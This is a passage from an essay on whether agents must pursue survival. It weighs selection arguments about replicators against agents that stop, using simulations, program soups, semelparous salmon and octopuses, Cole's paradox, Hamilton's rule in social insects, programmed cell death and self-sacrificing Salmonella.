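Z is a measurable trait, and W is an individual's number of descendants divided by the average number. The covariance measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants, and the last term is the average change in the trait between individuals and their descendants. We can apply this to sand if we count a surviving grain as its own single descendant. Suppose two grains have a hardness of 2, two have a hardness of 1, and only the hard ones survive. Average hardness rises from 1.5 to 2. W is 2 for the hard grains and 0 for the soft ones, so the covariance is 0.5. The last term is zero because no surviving grain changed, so the whole increase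 counts as selection.

Peter Godfrey-Smith nevertheless called it very artificial to extend Darwin's theory to things that do not reproduce. His main reason was that without multiplication, a type can become more common only while the population shrinks. The soft grains disappear and the hard ones make up a larger share of what remains, but there are no more hard grains than before. Okasha similarly thinks this weak kind of selection is uninteresting because it can't produce adaptations.

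This objection is about how much selection can achieve without copying, and a good argument supports it. Suppose that an improvement requires two changes, each of which happens to one individual in a million per generation. If an individual with the first change cannot copy itself, the second change must happen to that same individual, which would take about a million generations. If it has a million descendants that share the first change, we can expect the second to appear in about one generation. An eye requires many such changes, so copying is essential in practice.

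Bourrat accepts most of this but thinks persistence and reproduction are stages of one process. He supports this with simulations that begin with 5,000 "survivors", each with a fixed chance, between 0 and 99%, of surviving each unit of time.

- When nothing reproduced, the population soon died out.
- Bourrat then replaced one survivor with an individual that could produce offspring but couldn't pass on this ability. In a typical run, that individual was gone before time 300, and the whole population was gone by time 700.
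- He next let the mutant pass the ability on to a fifth of its offspring at most. The population shrank at first but was back to its full size by about time 100. Only about a tenth of its members could reproduce.
- When offspring also inherited their parent's chance of survival, individuals with the highest chance took over.
- In another version, he let mutations change how reliably parents passed on the ability to reproduce. By about time 104,000, more than 99.5% of the population could reproduce.

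The simulations show how a population of things that merely last could become a population of replicators once a few of them can reproduce. They don't explain where the ability to reproduce comes from, because Bourrat gave it to one individual. The soup experiments show that, at least for programs, that ability can arise from random code.

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has gone further and applied selection by persistence to the Earth's whole biosphere, even though there is only one and it has no offspring. He argues that a biosphere that has lasted a long time is more likely to have picked up features that help it last. For example, bacteria swap genes for reasons unrelated to the biosphere, but the swapping lets them adapt quickly when conditions change. Bourrat's *A Pricean formalization of Gaia* defends a similar idea with the Price equation.

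Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, criticise parts of Doolittle's case and distinguish two kinds of selection by persistence. In selection by survival, some things outlast others, as quartz does. Sequential selection can happen to a single system, which keeps changing until it reaches an arrangement that lasts.

Persistence and copying both affect how many things of a kind exist, so the selection argument holds whether or not this counts as natural selection. Making a stopping agent last twice as long only doubles its numbers, while a small increase in copying can take a population from a fixed size to exponential growth. Persistence also counts only while the thing is still an agent. A torpedo that misses its ship may lie on the seabed for a century, but it stops steering when its fuel runs out.

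### What the argument assumes

The calculation assumes that nobody makes stopping agents on purpose, and the result changes if someone does. Suppose each maker produces one stopping agent a day, and each agent lasts ten days. If the number of makers stays constant, there will be ten stopping agents for every maker. Even if the makers double every day, the stopping agents will outnumber them by about five to four. Selection may explain why the makers exist, but it gives us no reason to expect the agents they make to be rare.

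External copying can have a similar effect. In one version of their experiment, Cicala and colleagues had the computer copy one program over its partner, so programs did not need to copy themselves. The population then solved more of the harder tasks than when programs had to use some of their 32 bytes for replication.

Replicators also have to pass on the ability to replicate. If only a fraction f of the copies can make further copies, the population grows only when f × b is greater than d. If a replicator makes a copy every two days and lasts ten days on average, most of its copies can be defective, but more than a fifth must work. Reliable copying is an advantage in the soup too. Cicala and colleagues found that their compact replicators still worked after random changes more often than the earlier ones that used every byte, and took over even when solving tasks brought no advantage.

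Stopping agents become rare in absolute terms only if replicators also compete with them for something. In the calculation, the stopping agents are a tiny minority by day 20, but there are still 1,000 of them, as at the start. Their number would not fall if they lived on an island that replicators could not reach. In the soup, however, all the programs share the same memory, so replicators spread by destroying other programs. If replicators overwrote each stopping agent an average of one hour after it appeared, only about four of the 1,000 would be left at any time.

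Finally, there must be enough time. In the example, replicators take ten days to overtake the stopping agents, but if they doubled once a year they would take ten years. The first replicator also has to arise, which never happened in the observed SUBLEQ runs. Even then, a new line of replicators can die out by chance while it is still small. If copying and loss happen at random at constant rates, the chance that a line starting with one replicator eventually disappears is d/b, the rate of loss divided by the rate of copying. For the replicator that makes a copy every two days and lasts ten, this is one in five.

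The calculation also assumes that a stopping agent leaves no copies, but an agent could replicate before it stops. If an agent lasts for one day, makes two copies and then stops, its line doubles every day, as fast as the replicator in the example. So the argument gives us reason to expect stopping agents to be rare only if they stop before replicating.

### Rare in the world or rare in what we see

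Stopping agents might be common but hard to notice, partly because a survey at a single moment over-represents things that last. Suppose two kinds of agent each arise 100 times a day, but one lasts ten days and the other lasts 1,000. Once their numbers have settled, there are 1,000 of the first kind and 100,000 of the second. Short-lived agents would then make up only about 1% of the agents in a survey, although they are half of all the agents that arise.

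That 1% is a correct count of what exists at the time, but observers may also miss much of what exists. If a biologist briefly visits a pond every 100 days, an agent that lives there for ten days has about a one in ten chance of being there during a visit, while one that lives there for 1,000 days is certain to be. Short-lived agents are also harder to recognise. We usually decide that something has a goal after seeing it correct its course several times, and an agent that succeeds within a second gives us little chance to see this.

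In the soup experiments, for example, the original compression method could detect replicators only after they had taken over. By testing individual programs, Knierim and colleagues could also detect replicators that died out without spreading. Earlier observers would have missed these and might have concluded that replicators arose less often than they did.

Our observations are also biased, because we descend from replicators and could only have come into existence where replicators had already succeeded. We can therefore infer little from the replicators around us about how often replicators succeed elsewhere. There could be many planets where things with simple goals arise, reach those goals and stop, but where no one exists to observe them.

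We can separate real rarity from these biases in a soup of programs, because a computer can examine every program. Cicala and colleagues tested whole populations this way, and the programs that solved tasks without copying themselves did disappear. We have no comparable record for the early Earth. A short-lived chemical system that achieved something and fell apart four billion years ago would probably have left no trace, so we can't tell whether such systems were rare.

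### What a selection argument can show

Some kinds of agent, such as animals and bacteria, are common, while others are rare or absent. A kind of agent might be absent because it is impossible, because no process has ever produced it, or because such agents arise but disappear too quickly to accumulate. The absence alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The selection argument gives the last explanation for why stopping agents are rare, and it needs separate evidence that such agents are possible.

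Crowded regions are also easy to misread, because a trait can be common through shared ancestry, as ATP is among cells. To show that selection favours a trait, we need evidence that the trait evolved independently several times. In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) give the example of sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies even though their ancestors looked very different. This is good evidence that swimming quickly favours a certain shape.

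By that standard, the millions of species that reproduce give us only one origin of reproduction. The soup is most useful here, because takeovers in 40% of 1,000 runs amount to about 400 independent origins. When Cicala and colleagues removed the instruction that their compact replicators used for copying, along with two related ones, a different kind of compact replicator evolved instead. But all these runs used languages that make copying fairly easy. They show that replicators tend to take over in worlds of that kind, and SUBLEQ is a reason not to assume that every world is like that.

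John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agency, has proposed a general programme for arguments of this sort. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), he defines a selection theorem as any result about which kinds of agent will be selected for in a broad class of environments. The selection could come from natural selection, a market or the training of an AI system.

His main example comes from theories of rational choice. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with the drink she started with and less money. Coherence theorems show, roughly, that a person whose betting strategy is not needlessly worse than some alternative behaves as if she were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the average of how much she values each outcome, weighted by its probability. If a market drives out people who lose money for nothing,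 we should expect those who remain to behave like expected-utility maximisers.

Wentworth thinks the existing theorems have serious gaps. Many of them assume that an agent has no internal state that affects its choices, which is false of humans. The theorems can also leave out selection itself, proving only that one strategy does better than another. We then have to assume separately that something removes the strategies that do worse. The algebra of copying has similar limits. It proves that replicators will outnumber stopping agents when b exceeds d and the other assumptions hold, but we still have to check whether these conditions hold in a particular pond or computer.

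Even a perfect selection theorem would only predict which agents we should expect to find. The woman who pays for a series of swaps that brings her back to where she started is choosing badly, but she is still an agent, even after she runs out of money. Similarly, a stopping agent that leaves no copies has been outnumbered by agents that copy themselves, but it is still an agent and may have done exactly what it was trying to do.

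So the selection argument can't establish the contingent claim, because its conclusion that stopping agents are outnumbered presupposes that such agents are possible. Someone who thinks that agents must pursue survival can accept all the arithmetic and reply that the 1,000 short-lived things were never agents.

But the selection argument does weaken one reason for holding the constitutive claim. Suppose someone undecided between the constitutive and contingent claims learns that nearly all known agents preserve themselves and come from lines that reproduce. If she thought this was certain under the constitutive claim but only 20% likely under the contingent claim, she should now be about 83% confident in the constitutive claim. If the selection argument convinces her that it was 95% likely under the contingent claim, her confidence should be only about 51%, and counting more agents of the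 same familiar kinds will not help her decide.

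## Pacific salmon and octopuses: animals that reproduce once and die

The selection argument gives no reason to expect agents that stop to be rare if they replicate first. Pacific salmon and most octopuses do roughly this. They grow for months or years, breed once and die soon afterwards. Biologists call this semelparity. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026) found reports of it in about 5,000 of the million or so named animal species.

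### How a salmon dies

Sockeye salmon feed in the ocean and return to fresh water to spawn. They stop eating on the way and then live off their own bodies. *Semelparous Death as one Element of Iteroparous Aging Gone Large* describes how they break down muscle to power the swim upriver and to grow features such as the male's hump and hooked jaw. Hendry and Berg estimated that between entering fresh water and dying, a female sockeye uses about 74% of her energy on reproduction and a male about 66%.

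The salmon's death looks more like a programme than the result of wear. A programme is a sequence that the animal's own development sets off, and it runs to the same end however hard the animal has worked. Wear builds up with use, so a salmon that did less should last longer. According to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, however, salmon do not die directly of exhaustion, and how often they mate makes no difference. Their level of cortisol, a stress hormone, rises steeply. Their tissues then degenerate, and their bodies can no longer keep internal conditions stable.

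Kokanee are sockeye that spend their whole lives in fresh water. They too normally die after spawning, although they never migrate from the sea. Kokanee usually mature and die at about four years old, but in 1961 the physiologist O. H. Robertson reported that some lived to about eight after he removed their gonads, which had not yet begun to develop. Other researchers later sterilised kokanee with a hormone and released them into a lake. The treated fish made up a larger share of the catch at older ages, and some outlived the normal span.

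Gems, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Reproductive Suicide*, report that blocking maturation can also prevent this kind of death in other animals that breed once. In animals that breed repeatedly, removing the cells that produce eggs and sperm can also lengthen life, but only slightly.

Robertson's experiment does not show that a salmon could recover from spawning, because his fish never spawned. Chinook, another Pacific salmon, provide better evidence. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez report that some hatchery-raised males recovered after breeding and spawned a second and a third time. But male chinook spawn again only if they have not migrated, so wear may still contribute to the deaths of those that have.

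Even if a programme kills the salmon, its function may be to get the fish to the spawning ground. Cortisol helps release energy from muscle, and the salmon needs that energy for the journey because it has stopped eating.

### How an octopus dies

Wang and Ragsdale (2018), in *Multiple optic gland signaling pathways implicated in octopus maternal behaviors and death*, watched 16 brooding California two-spot octopuses, each with live crabs available every day. The mothers went through three stages:

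1. Feeding: for about eight days on average, the mother guarded her eggs, stroked them with her suckers and blew water over them. She ate nearly as many crabs as an unmated female but caught only those that came past her den.
2. Fasting: she still tended the eggs but ignored the crabs. No female that had gone four days without eating ever ate again.
3. Decline: after about 11 days of fasting on average, she left the eggs. Some mothers sat limply on the bottom of the tank. Others slammed into its corners until they had deep wounds, which did not heal, and a few ate the tips of their own arms.

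Hunger alone doesn't explain the decline. Female common octopuses can go more than 38 days without food in a laboratory and stay alert even after losing a lot of weight.

In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky showed that an operation could stop the process. He took female Caribbean two-spot octopuses that had laid eggs and stopped eating, and removed their optic glands, a pair of small organs between the brain and the lobes that process vision. The females abandoned their eggs, began to eat again and gained weight. They lived 5.75 months longer than females that kept their glands, which is a long time for such animals, since the California species lives for about a year.

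Some of Wodinsky's females mated again and, according to Wang (2018) in *Molecular Neuroendocrinology of Maternal Behaviors and Death in the California Two-Spot Octopus*, laid a second clutch. The first clutch had therefore not used up all their bodily reserves. The result may not hold for every octopus, because researchers had not studied the effect in any other cephalopod species when *Cephalopods as Predators* (2017) reviewed the subject.

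The optic glands also start reproduction. The brain normally inhibits them through a nerve. When Martin and Joyce Wells cut this nerve in young females, the glands swelled, and within a month the ovary could grow from 1/500 of the animal's weight to a fifth. O'Dor and Wells (1978), in *Reproduction Versus Somatic Growth*, found that active glands suppress protein production in the muscles and leave more amino acids free, as we would expect if the body were diverting material to the eggs. So the octopus's death, like the salmon's, could be a side effect of a system that exists for reproduction.

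Wang and Ragsdale suggest that the mother's death may be useful because octopuses are cannibals, and a mother that survived might eat her young. They also point out that octopuses keep growing as adults, so if none of them died, hatchlings might be unable to compete with huge older octopuses. The first suggestion is more plausible because the mother's own offspring benefit. Under the second, a mother that survived while all the others died would have the advantage of size and could breed again, so selection would tend to favour her.

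To find out what the glands do, Wang and Ragsdale measured which genes were active in them at each stage. After mating, the glands made much less of several small proteins that influence feeding, and more of the enzymes that process cholesterol, the raw material for steroid hormones. When fasting began, the glands made more of a protein that interferes with insulin-like signals. In fruit flies, a related protein can make tissue waste away whether or not the fly is eating. Wang and Ragsdale concluded that the glands use several signals rather than a single "self-destruct" hormone.

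In 2022 Wang, Ragsdale and two chemists found three pathways that increase steroid hormones after reproduction, one of which makes progesterone, according to SciTechDaily. But a chemical can increase before death without causing it, and the 2018 study had only two samples from the final stage. In *Steroids May Explain Octopuses' Self-Starvation*, Carstens says only that the hormones "may be responsible". The lesser Pacific striped octopus could help show whether the hormones cause death. Pappas reports that it can brood several clutches without destroying itself, and according to UChicago News' *What causes the octopus death spiral?*, Wang plans to study its glands.

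### What the octopus is trying to do

A fasting female octopus does not eat the crabs within her reach, even though Wodinsky's operation shows that a female in her condition could still live for months. She does not pursue survival when it is possible, which counts against the view that continued existence is the final goal of every agent.

A defender of the survival view can correctly reply that the mother octopus preserved herself until she bred, and that her hearts and gills still keep her alive. Her case is therefore compatible with the view that every agent must be a self-maintaining system. But the definition that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed also requires that an agent's behaviour help to maintain the agent. Blowing water over the eggs does nothing to maintain the mother, yet she directs it as competently as she once directed her hunting.

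The octopus is a less clear case of a stopping agent than the torpedo, because she does not simply reach her goal and stop. Wodinsky's operation prevented the females' early death, but it also made them abandon their eggs before hatching, so it doesn't show what an octopus would do if she finished brooding in good health. An untreated mother may also stay active after she leaves her eggs, though the purpose of this activity is unclear.

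The experiments don't show that reproduction is the animal's own goal either. The mother might want offspring, or she might only want to guard and clean the eggs, which selection favoured because it usually led to offspring. As long as the eggs were healthy, she would behave the same way in either case. Unmated octopuses in aquariums sometimes lay infertile eggs and tend them for the rest of their lives, which suggests that the goal concerns eggs. But someone could say that they want offspring and are mistaken, just as we could say that Adler's mutant bacteria were looking for food and failing.

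The operation doesn't show which of these descriptions is right, because it changes the mother's hormones and not her information about the eggs. We therefore can't infer from her response which outcome she cared about. The operation also doesn't show that tending the eggs was never her goal, since hunger depends on hormones too, and we still say that a hungry octopus wants to eat. Under either description, the fasting mother's goal is not to stay alive.

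### Cole's paradox

Evolutionary biologists used to puzzle over why any animal survives breeding. In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole calculated how much an annual species, which breeds at age one and dies, would gain by living on to breed every year. The gain was "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size" (quoted in Gleeson 1987, *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result*).

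If all the young survive, an animal that has 100 offspring and dies leaves 100 animals for next year. One that has 100 offspring and lives leaves 101, counting herself. So having 101 offspring and dying would do just as well as having 100 every year and living for ever. Producing one extra offspring seems much easier than living for ever, so nearly every species should breed once and die. Most do not, and this is Cole's paradox.

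Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved it by allowing adults and young to have different chances of survival. Let C be the chance that a newborn survives its first year, and P the chance that an adult which has bred survives to breed again. Let Ba be the number of young in the brood of an animal that breeds once, and Bp the number in each brood of an animal that breeds repeatedly. If the young can breed at one year old, each adult contributes the following number of adults to the next year:

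Breeds once: C·Ba

Breeds repeatedly: C·Bp + P

These are the growth rates of the two types. (Teaching notes from Brown University use the same pair of equations to compare annual and perennial plants.) Breeding once wins when

C·Ba > C·Bp + P

or, dividing both sides by C, when

Ba > Bp + P/C

So P/C is the number of extra young an animal must have to make up for dying. Cole's result is the special case in which P and C are both 1.

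| Survival of young (C) | Survival of adults (P) | Extra young needed (P/C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 |

Suppose C is 0.01 and a repeated breeder has 100 young each time. If half the adults survive, its growth rate is 1 + 0.5, or 1.5, and an animal that breeds once needs more than 150 young to exceed that rate. If only one adult in twenty survives, the repeated breeder's growth rate is 1.05, and the animal that breeds once needs more than 105 young.

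Whether evolution favours dying after breeding depends on how well adults survive compared with the young, so a dangerous world doesn't favour it by itself. In the last row of the table, adults and young are both ten times less likely to survive, and the number of extra offspring needed is 50 again.

Salmon take several years to mature, so they don't fit the assumption that young breed at one year old. The delay makes no difference in a population of constant size, provided C is the chance of surviving to first breeding. In a growing population, young that take years to mature add less to growth than a parent who can breed again next year, so the condition for breeding once is harder to meet.

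The formula also shows that selection can favour breeding once and dying even when adults would otherwise survive well, if holding back reduces the number of offspring enough. Suppose that C is 0.01, that an animal has 100 young if it puts everything into breeding and dies, and that it has a 50% chance of surviving if it puts in half as much. Breeding once then gives a growth rate of 1. If half the effort still produces 80 young, the repeated breeder's growth rate is higher, at 0.8 + 0.5, or 1.3. If half the effort produces only 20, its growth rate is 0.7, and breeding once wins. In later models, including Schaffer's, effort is a matter of degree, and breeding once also does well when the last part of the effort produces disproportionately many young.

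### Does the model fit real animals?

P is hard to measure in an animal that always dies after breeding, because it is the chance that the animal would have survived if it had put less into breeding. Biologists instead compare populations or related species, some of which breed once and some repeatedly. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez review the results.

The formula predicts that a low P favours breeding once, and salmon and their relatives fit this prediction fairly well. Bernard Crespi and Rudolf Teo compared 12 species that migrate to the sea with seven freshwater populations. Fish that breed once had long, risky migrations and the largest bodies and eggs, while freshwater fish with short migrations bred repeatedly. Holly Kindsvater and colleagues studied 363 populations of 13 species and found that breeding once evolves where the risk of death is high for reasons outside the fish's control,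 or where producing large eggs greatly reduces the mother's chance of survival.

Programmed death has evolved only once among female salmonids (the family that includes salmon and trout), so the Pacific species that share it are not independent evidence. Kokanee migrate only short distances but still die after breeding, perhaps because they inherited the programme from sockeye that went to sea. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez say that salmonids that breed once use more than 70% of their energy reserves on reproduction, while the others use less than 60%. But they also cite a figure of 60 to 70% for Norwegian Atlantic salmon, which can breed repeatedly, so the gap may be less clear.

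In one family of earwigs, breeding only once has also evolved independently in females at least three times, each time as the insects spread into colder places where a mother is unlikely to live to breed in a second season. The evidence comes from a comparison of only seven of the family's 65 genera.

Antechinuses, small insect-eating marsupials from Australia, need the other explanation. The males mate for 12 to 14 hours at a time during a short season, and all of them die within weeks unless they have been castrated. The females share their nests and home ranges but can live for two years and breed twice, so the surroundings can't be what prevents males from surviving. Across 52 marsupial species, males survived less well after mating in species with larger testes and longer copulations, which are signs of strong competition between the sperm of different males. If a male saved some of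 his strength, rivals would probably father most of the offspring he could have had, so selection can favour a fatal effort even when P is not low.

The tests that Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez review cover marsupials, salmonids, earwigs and spiders, but not octopuses. Until someone runs similar tests on octopuses, we can use the formula to work out what conditions would make the mother's death worthwhile, but we won't know whether octopuses meet them.

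### Survival without replication, and replication without survival

In Charnov and Schaffer's model, an adult can add to next year's population by surviving or by producing young, and selection can favor high or low adult survival. One Antarctic sea star goes without food for months while it broods its young, then takes two years to recover before breeding again. A female pink salmon instead puts all her resources into a single spawning and then dies.

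Selection can't set reproduction to zero in the same way, because the growth rate of a type that has no young is P, which is never more than 1.

An individual can live without reproducing, as mules do. Robertson's castrated kokanee could not reproduce, yet some of them went on feeding and swimming for years after they would normally have died. The fasting octopus had reproduced and was tending her eggs, but she ignored the food that would have kept her alive. Because an animal can pursue survival without replicating, and vice versa, an argument that one is necessary to agency can't be assumed to work for the other.

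## Worker bees and body cells: agents that neither survive nor leave descendants

Unlike the castrated kokanee and the fasting octopus, a honeybee worker may fail both to survive and to reproduce. She will probably never have offspring, and she usually dies if she stings a mammal. But she is a capable agent in the working sense. She can find flowers several kilometres away, bring what she collects back to the hive, and chase a fleeing intruder.

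The worker's sting has barbs that catch in a mammal's skin. As she pulls away, the stinging apparatus tears out of her body, which kills her. According to *Appetite for self-destruction*, a paper on stingless bees that die biting intruders, losing the sting delivers more venom and releases a scent that alarms other bees. The severed apparatus can keep pulsating long afterwards.

*Envenomation Leads to Venom Protein Reduction and a Recovery Period* points out that bumblebee workers lack the adaptations that make stinging fatal for honeybees. Fatal defence has evolved several times among social insects. Some ants, for example, rupture their own body walls to release defensive chemicals. So selection seems to favour fatal defence in some circumstances.

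A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she has ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. She rarely does so while the colony has a queen. Kirk Visscher estimated in 1989 that only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. If the queen dies and the colony fails to replace her, many workers start laying. So the honeybee worker, unlike the mule, can reproduce and might pass Kauffman's test. A fire ant worker would fail it because she has no ovaries, though she also forages and defends her nest.

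### Hamilton's rule

It may seem odd that natural selection produces workers that leave no descendants. The evolutionary biologist William Hamilton gave the standard explanation in 1964. A gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives, because they are likely to carry copies of the same gene. Roughly, selection favours helping a relative when

rB > C

Here B is the number of extra offspring the relative has, C is the number the helper loses, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of a given gene. Suppose a gene makes a man give up one child so that his full brother can have three more. Full brothers have a relatedness of 1/2, so rB is 1.5. This is greater than C, which is 1, so the gene tends to spread.

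Relatedness is less familiar in bees, because males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes. A male therefore passes the same genes to all his daughters. Two workers with the same father share all of the half they got from him and, on average, half of what they got from their mother, so their relatedness is 3/4. With different fathers it is only 1/4. If the queen mates with m males who father equal numbers of workers, two workers have the same father with probability 1/m, and their average relatedness is

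G = 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/m

*Polyandry may mitigate the negative impact of reproductive interference among bumblebees* uses this formula with an "effective" number of mates, which accounts for some males fathering more workers than others. If one male fathers 80% of the workers and another fathers 20%, the effective number is 1/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5.

*Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* found an average of 2.82 effective mates per queen in an ant whose sex is determined the same way as a honeybee's. Estimates for honeybees are usually around 12. The table shows how closely a worker is related to the young she might help raise, and its values account for males having only one set of chromosomes.

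| Effective mates | Sister | Another worker's son | Queen's son | Own son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2.82 (red honey ant) | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 12 (honeybee) | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Hamilton's rule is easiest to apply to bees by multiplying the number of young gained or lost by the worker's relatedness to them. A honeybee worker who gives up one son loses 0.5. If this lets the colony raise extra males from the queen's eggs, it must raise more than two to outweigh the loss. If it raises extra queens instead, it needs more than 1.7. If the colony's queen had mated only once, one new queen would be enough, because the worker's relatedness to her would be 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 lost.

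So we might expect workers to give up reproduction mainly when queens mate with one male. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* defends this view and cites evidence that helping siblings is associated with monogamy in insects, birds and mammals. But in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2015) modelled genes for sterility and found that non-reproductive workers can evolve even when queens mate several times. The most important factor in their model was how the colony's output changed as more workers stopped laying eggs. The honeybee may be less puzzling than its table entry suggests, because its workers probably became helpers before multiple mating evolved.

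Once workers hardly ever breed, dying costs them very little in Hamilton's terms. Suppose a worker would have left an average of 0.01 sons if she had not stung. Her loss is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005, which an extra 0.02 of the queen's sons would repay. If the colony would otherwise go on to raise 2,000 of the queen's sons, her sting only has to improve its chance of survival by one in 100,000. (This ignores the work she would have done in her remaining weeks, so the real threshold is higher.)

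### Workers that stop each other from breeding

The table also suggests why workers have so few sons. When the queen has more than two effective mates, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. She would gain most from raising her own sons, but she also gains by destroying other workers' eggs. Honeybee workers do eat one another's eggs, which biologists call worker policing.

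Relatedness may not be the main reason for policing. In one colony of the red honey ant, whose queen had 3.53 effective mates, workers produced 12 of the 18 males. Workers in that species are scattered through many small chambers, which may make policing difficult. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that in most of them queens produced most of the males. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a summary of their study, concludes that workers police each other to keep the colony efficient, and not purely because of relatedness. If many workers laid eggs, fewer would be left to do the work.

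This explains how selection could produce workers that die for their colonies, but it doesn't follow that a worker is trying to spread her genes. When a beekeeper replaces a queen, the old workers are soon tending and defending a stranger's young, and they keep doing so, much as an unmated octopus tends infertile eggs. A worker's behaviour fits the goal of driving intruders away from the hive much better than the goal of copying her genes.

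### Cells that die on schedule

Cells within an animal can also die without leaving descendants. Biologists have traced every cell division in the roundworm *C. elegans* from egg to adult. A developing hermaphrodite produces 1,090 cells, not counting those that give rise to eggs and sperm. Of these, 131 die at predictable times and places, leaving 959 in the adult.

In 1986 Hilary Ellis and Robert Horvitz reported that mutations in either of two genes, *ced-3* and *ced-4*, prevent nearly all of these deaths. The extra cells survive, and the mutant worms look and behave much like ordinary ones and can reproduce. Junying Yuan and Horvitz later studied worms in which only some cells had working copies of the genes. Whether a cell died depended on its own genes, not its neighbours', so the cell takes part in killing itself. Neighbouring cells then engulf the remains.

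Some of the rescued cells can even function. A nerve cell called M4 controls part of the worm's throat, and a young worm normally can't feed without it. M4 has a sister cell that dies during normal development but survives in *ced-3* mutants. When Leon Avery and Horvitz destroyed M4 with a laser in these mutants, the sister could sometimes take over its work. So the sister normally dies because of a programme, as the salmon does, rather than because it is defective, and it can go on living when the programme is blocked.

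This is good evidence that selection can favour parts that do not preserve themselves, but weaker evidence about agents, because many of the 131 cells die within about an hour of forming, having done little. The tail-spike cell is an exception. It helps shape the tip of the tail and dies a few hours later.

A human neutrophil, a white blood cell that hunts bacteria, is a much better example of an agent. A film from the 1950s shows one crawling after a bacterium and turning each time the bacterium changes direction. Neutrophils follow chemical gradients, as *E. coli* does, and can find a target from many starting points. But a mature neutrophil does not divide, and it usually dies within days. Some burst and release strands of their own DNA, which trap bacteria. If *E. coli* is an agent because of how it gets to sugar, it is hard to see why a neutrophil, which finds bacteria in a similar way,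 would not be one too.

### Salmonella that die for their clone

Single-celled organisms can also sacrifice themselves. The standard example is *Salmonella*, which Martin Ackermann and colleagues studied using experiments on infected mice and a mathematical model. According to ETH Zurich (2008), *Salmonella* normally grows poorly in the gut because the resident bacteria compete with it. Inflammation suppresses those bacteria, but to cause it, some *Salmonella* cells have to invade the gut wall, where the immune system kills them. Others stay in the gut and multiply once the competition has gone.

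The *Salmonella* cells that invade and those that stay behind are genetically identical. When a cell divides, its two daughters receive slightly different amounts of molecules by chance, and the cell's chemistry can amplify the difference. This can determine whether a daughter produces the molecular needle that lets *Salmonella* enter the gut wall. *Teamwork against mutant free riders* (2013), from the Swiss water research institute Eawag, describes a follow-up study in which about a quarter of the *Salmonella* in the guts of infected mice were producing the needle.

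Making the machinery slows a cell's growth, even if the cell never gets to use it. Sturm, Heinemann and colleagues (2011), in *The Cost of Virulence*, filmed *Salmonella* growing on a laboratory gel. Cells with the machinery doubled about every 46 minutes (a growth rate of 0.90 an hour), and cells without it about every 32 minutes (1.30 an hour). At these rates, if no cell switched type, the ratio of cells without the machinery to cells with it would grow about 55-fold in ten hours. In practice, the share of cells with the machinery rose from under 10% to about 60% as a culture grew dense, because more cells kept switching it on. Mutants that could not switch it on outcompeted normal *Salmonella* in mixed cultures.

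In the 2008 model, a tendency to invade and die can persist because only some of the cells that carry the genes for it invade. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 *Salmonella* cells reach a gut and at least 100 have to invade to cause inflammation. If at least 100 invade, each cell that stays behind leaves 100 descendants. Otherwise, each leaves only one.

- If none of the cells invade, they leave 1,000 descendants.
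- If they all invade, they leave none.
- If a quarter of them invade, the other 750 leave 75,000.

But a mutant that never invades can cheat. Suppose half the cells are such mutants and each of the others invades with probability 1/4. About 125 cells invade, which is enough. The remaining 375 normal cells leave 37,500 descendants, and the 500 mutants leave 50,000. The mutants do better in a mixed gut, even though a gut with only normal cells does better than one with only mutants. The tendency to invade can therefore persist if cells that have it mostly share a gut with one another, as they will if only a few bacteria start each infection. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* develops this idea in a more general model.

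Mutants of this kind arise in mice. *Rampant Cheating by Pathogens?* reports that *Salmonella* without the needle can't establish an infection properly on their own but outcompete normal *Salmonella* in the same animal. The population they leave behind infects new mice poorly. According to *Stabilization of cooperative virulence by the expression of an avirulent phenotype*, the mutants take over more slowly when the clone includes many normal cells that hold back, because those cells grow just as fast as the mutants but can produce invaders later. Without the cells that hold back, the inflammation ends early and the animal soon clears the infection.

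The invaders may not all die without descendants. *Salmonella enterica Serovar Typhimurium Exploits Cycling through Epithelial Cells* reports that in enteroids, miniature guts grown in the laboratory, *Salmonella* can enter cells of the gut lining, multiply inside them and return to the gut when the lining sheds those cells. Enteroids lack a full immune system, so the experiments do not show how many invaders survive in an animal. Still, it is safer to call invasion very dangerous for a *Salmonella* cell than always fatal.

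### Cancer as selection inside one body

The body illustrates the selection argument well because it contains both cells that stop dividing and cells that could keep dividing. In the deepest layer of the skin, cells divide to replace those lost at the surface. On average, one of the two daughter cells stays there and can divide again, while the other stops dividing, moves outwards and dies as part of the skin's protective layer. The number of dividing cells therefore stays about the same.

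A mutation can upset this balance. Suppose it makes each division produce an average of 1.01 cells, instead of one, that can divide again. After 500 divisions, or about ten years at one a week, the mutant line would on average have about 145 times as many dividing cells as it started with (1.01^500). Most such lines would die out by chance while they were small, so the average surviving line would be even larger. Like the replicators in the soup, the mutant cells can spread without having spreading as a goal.

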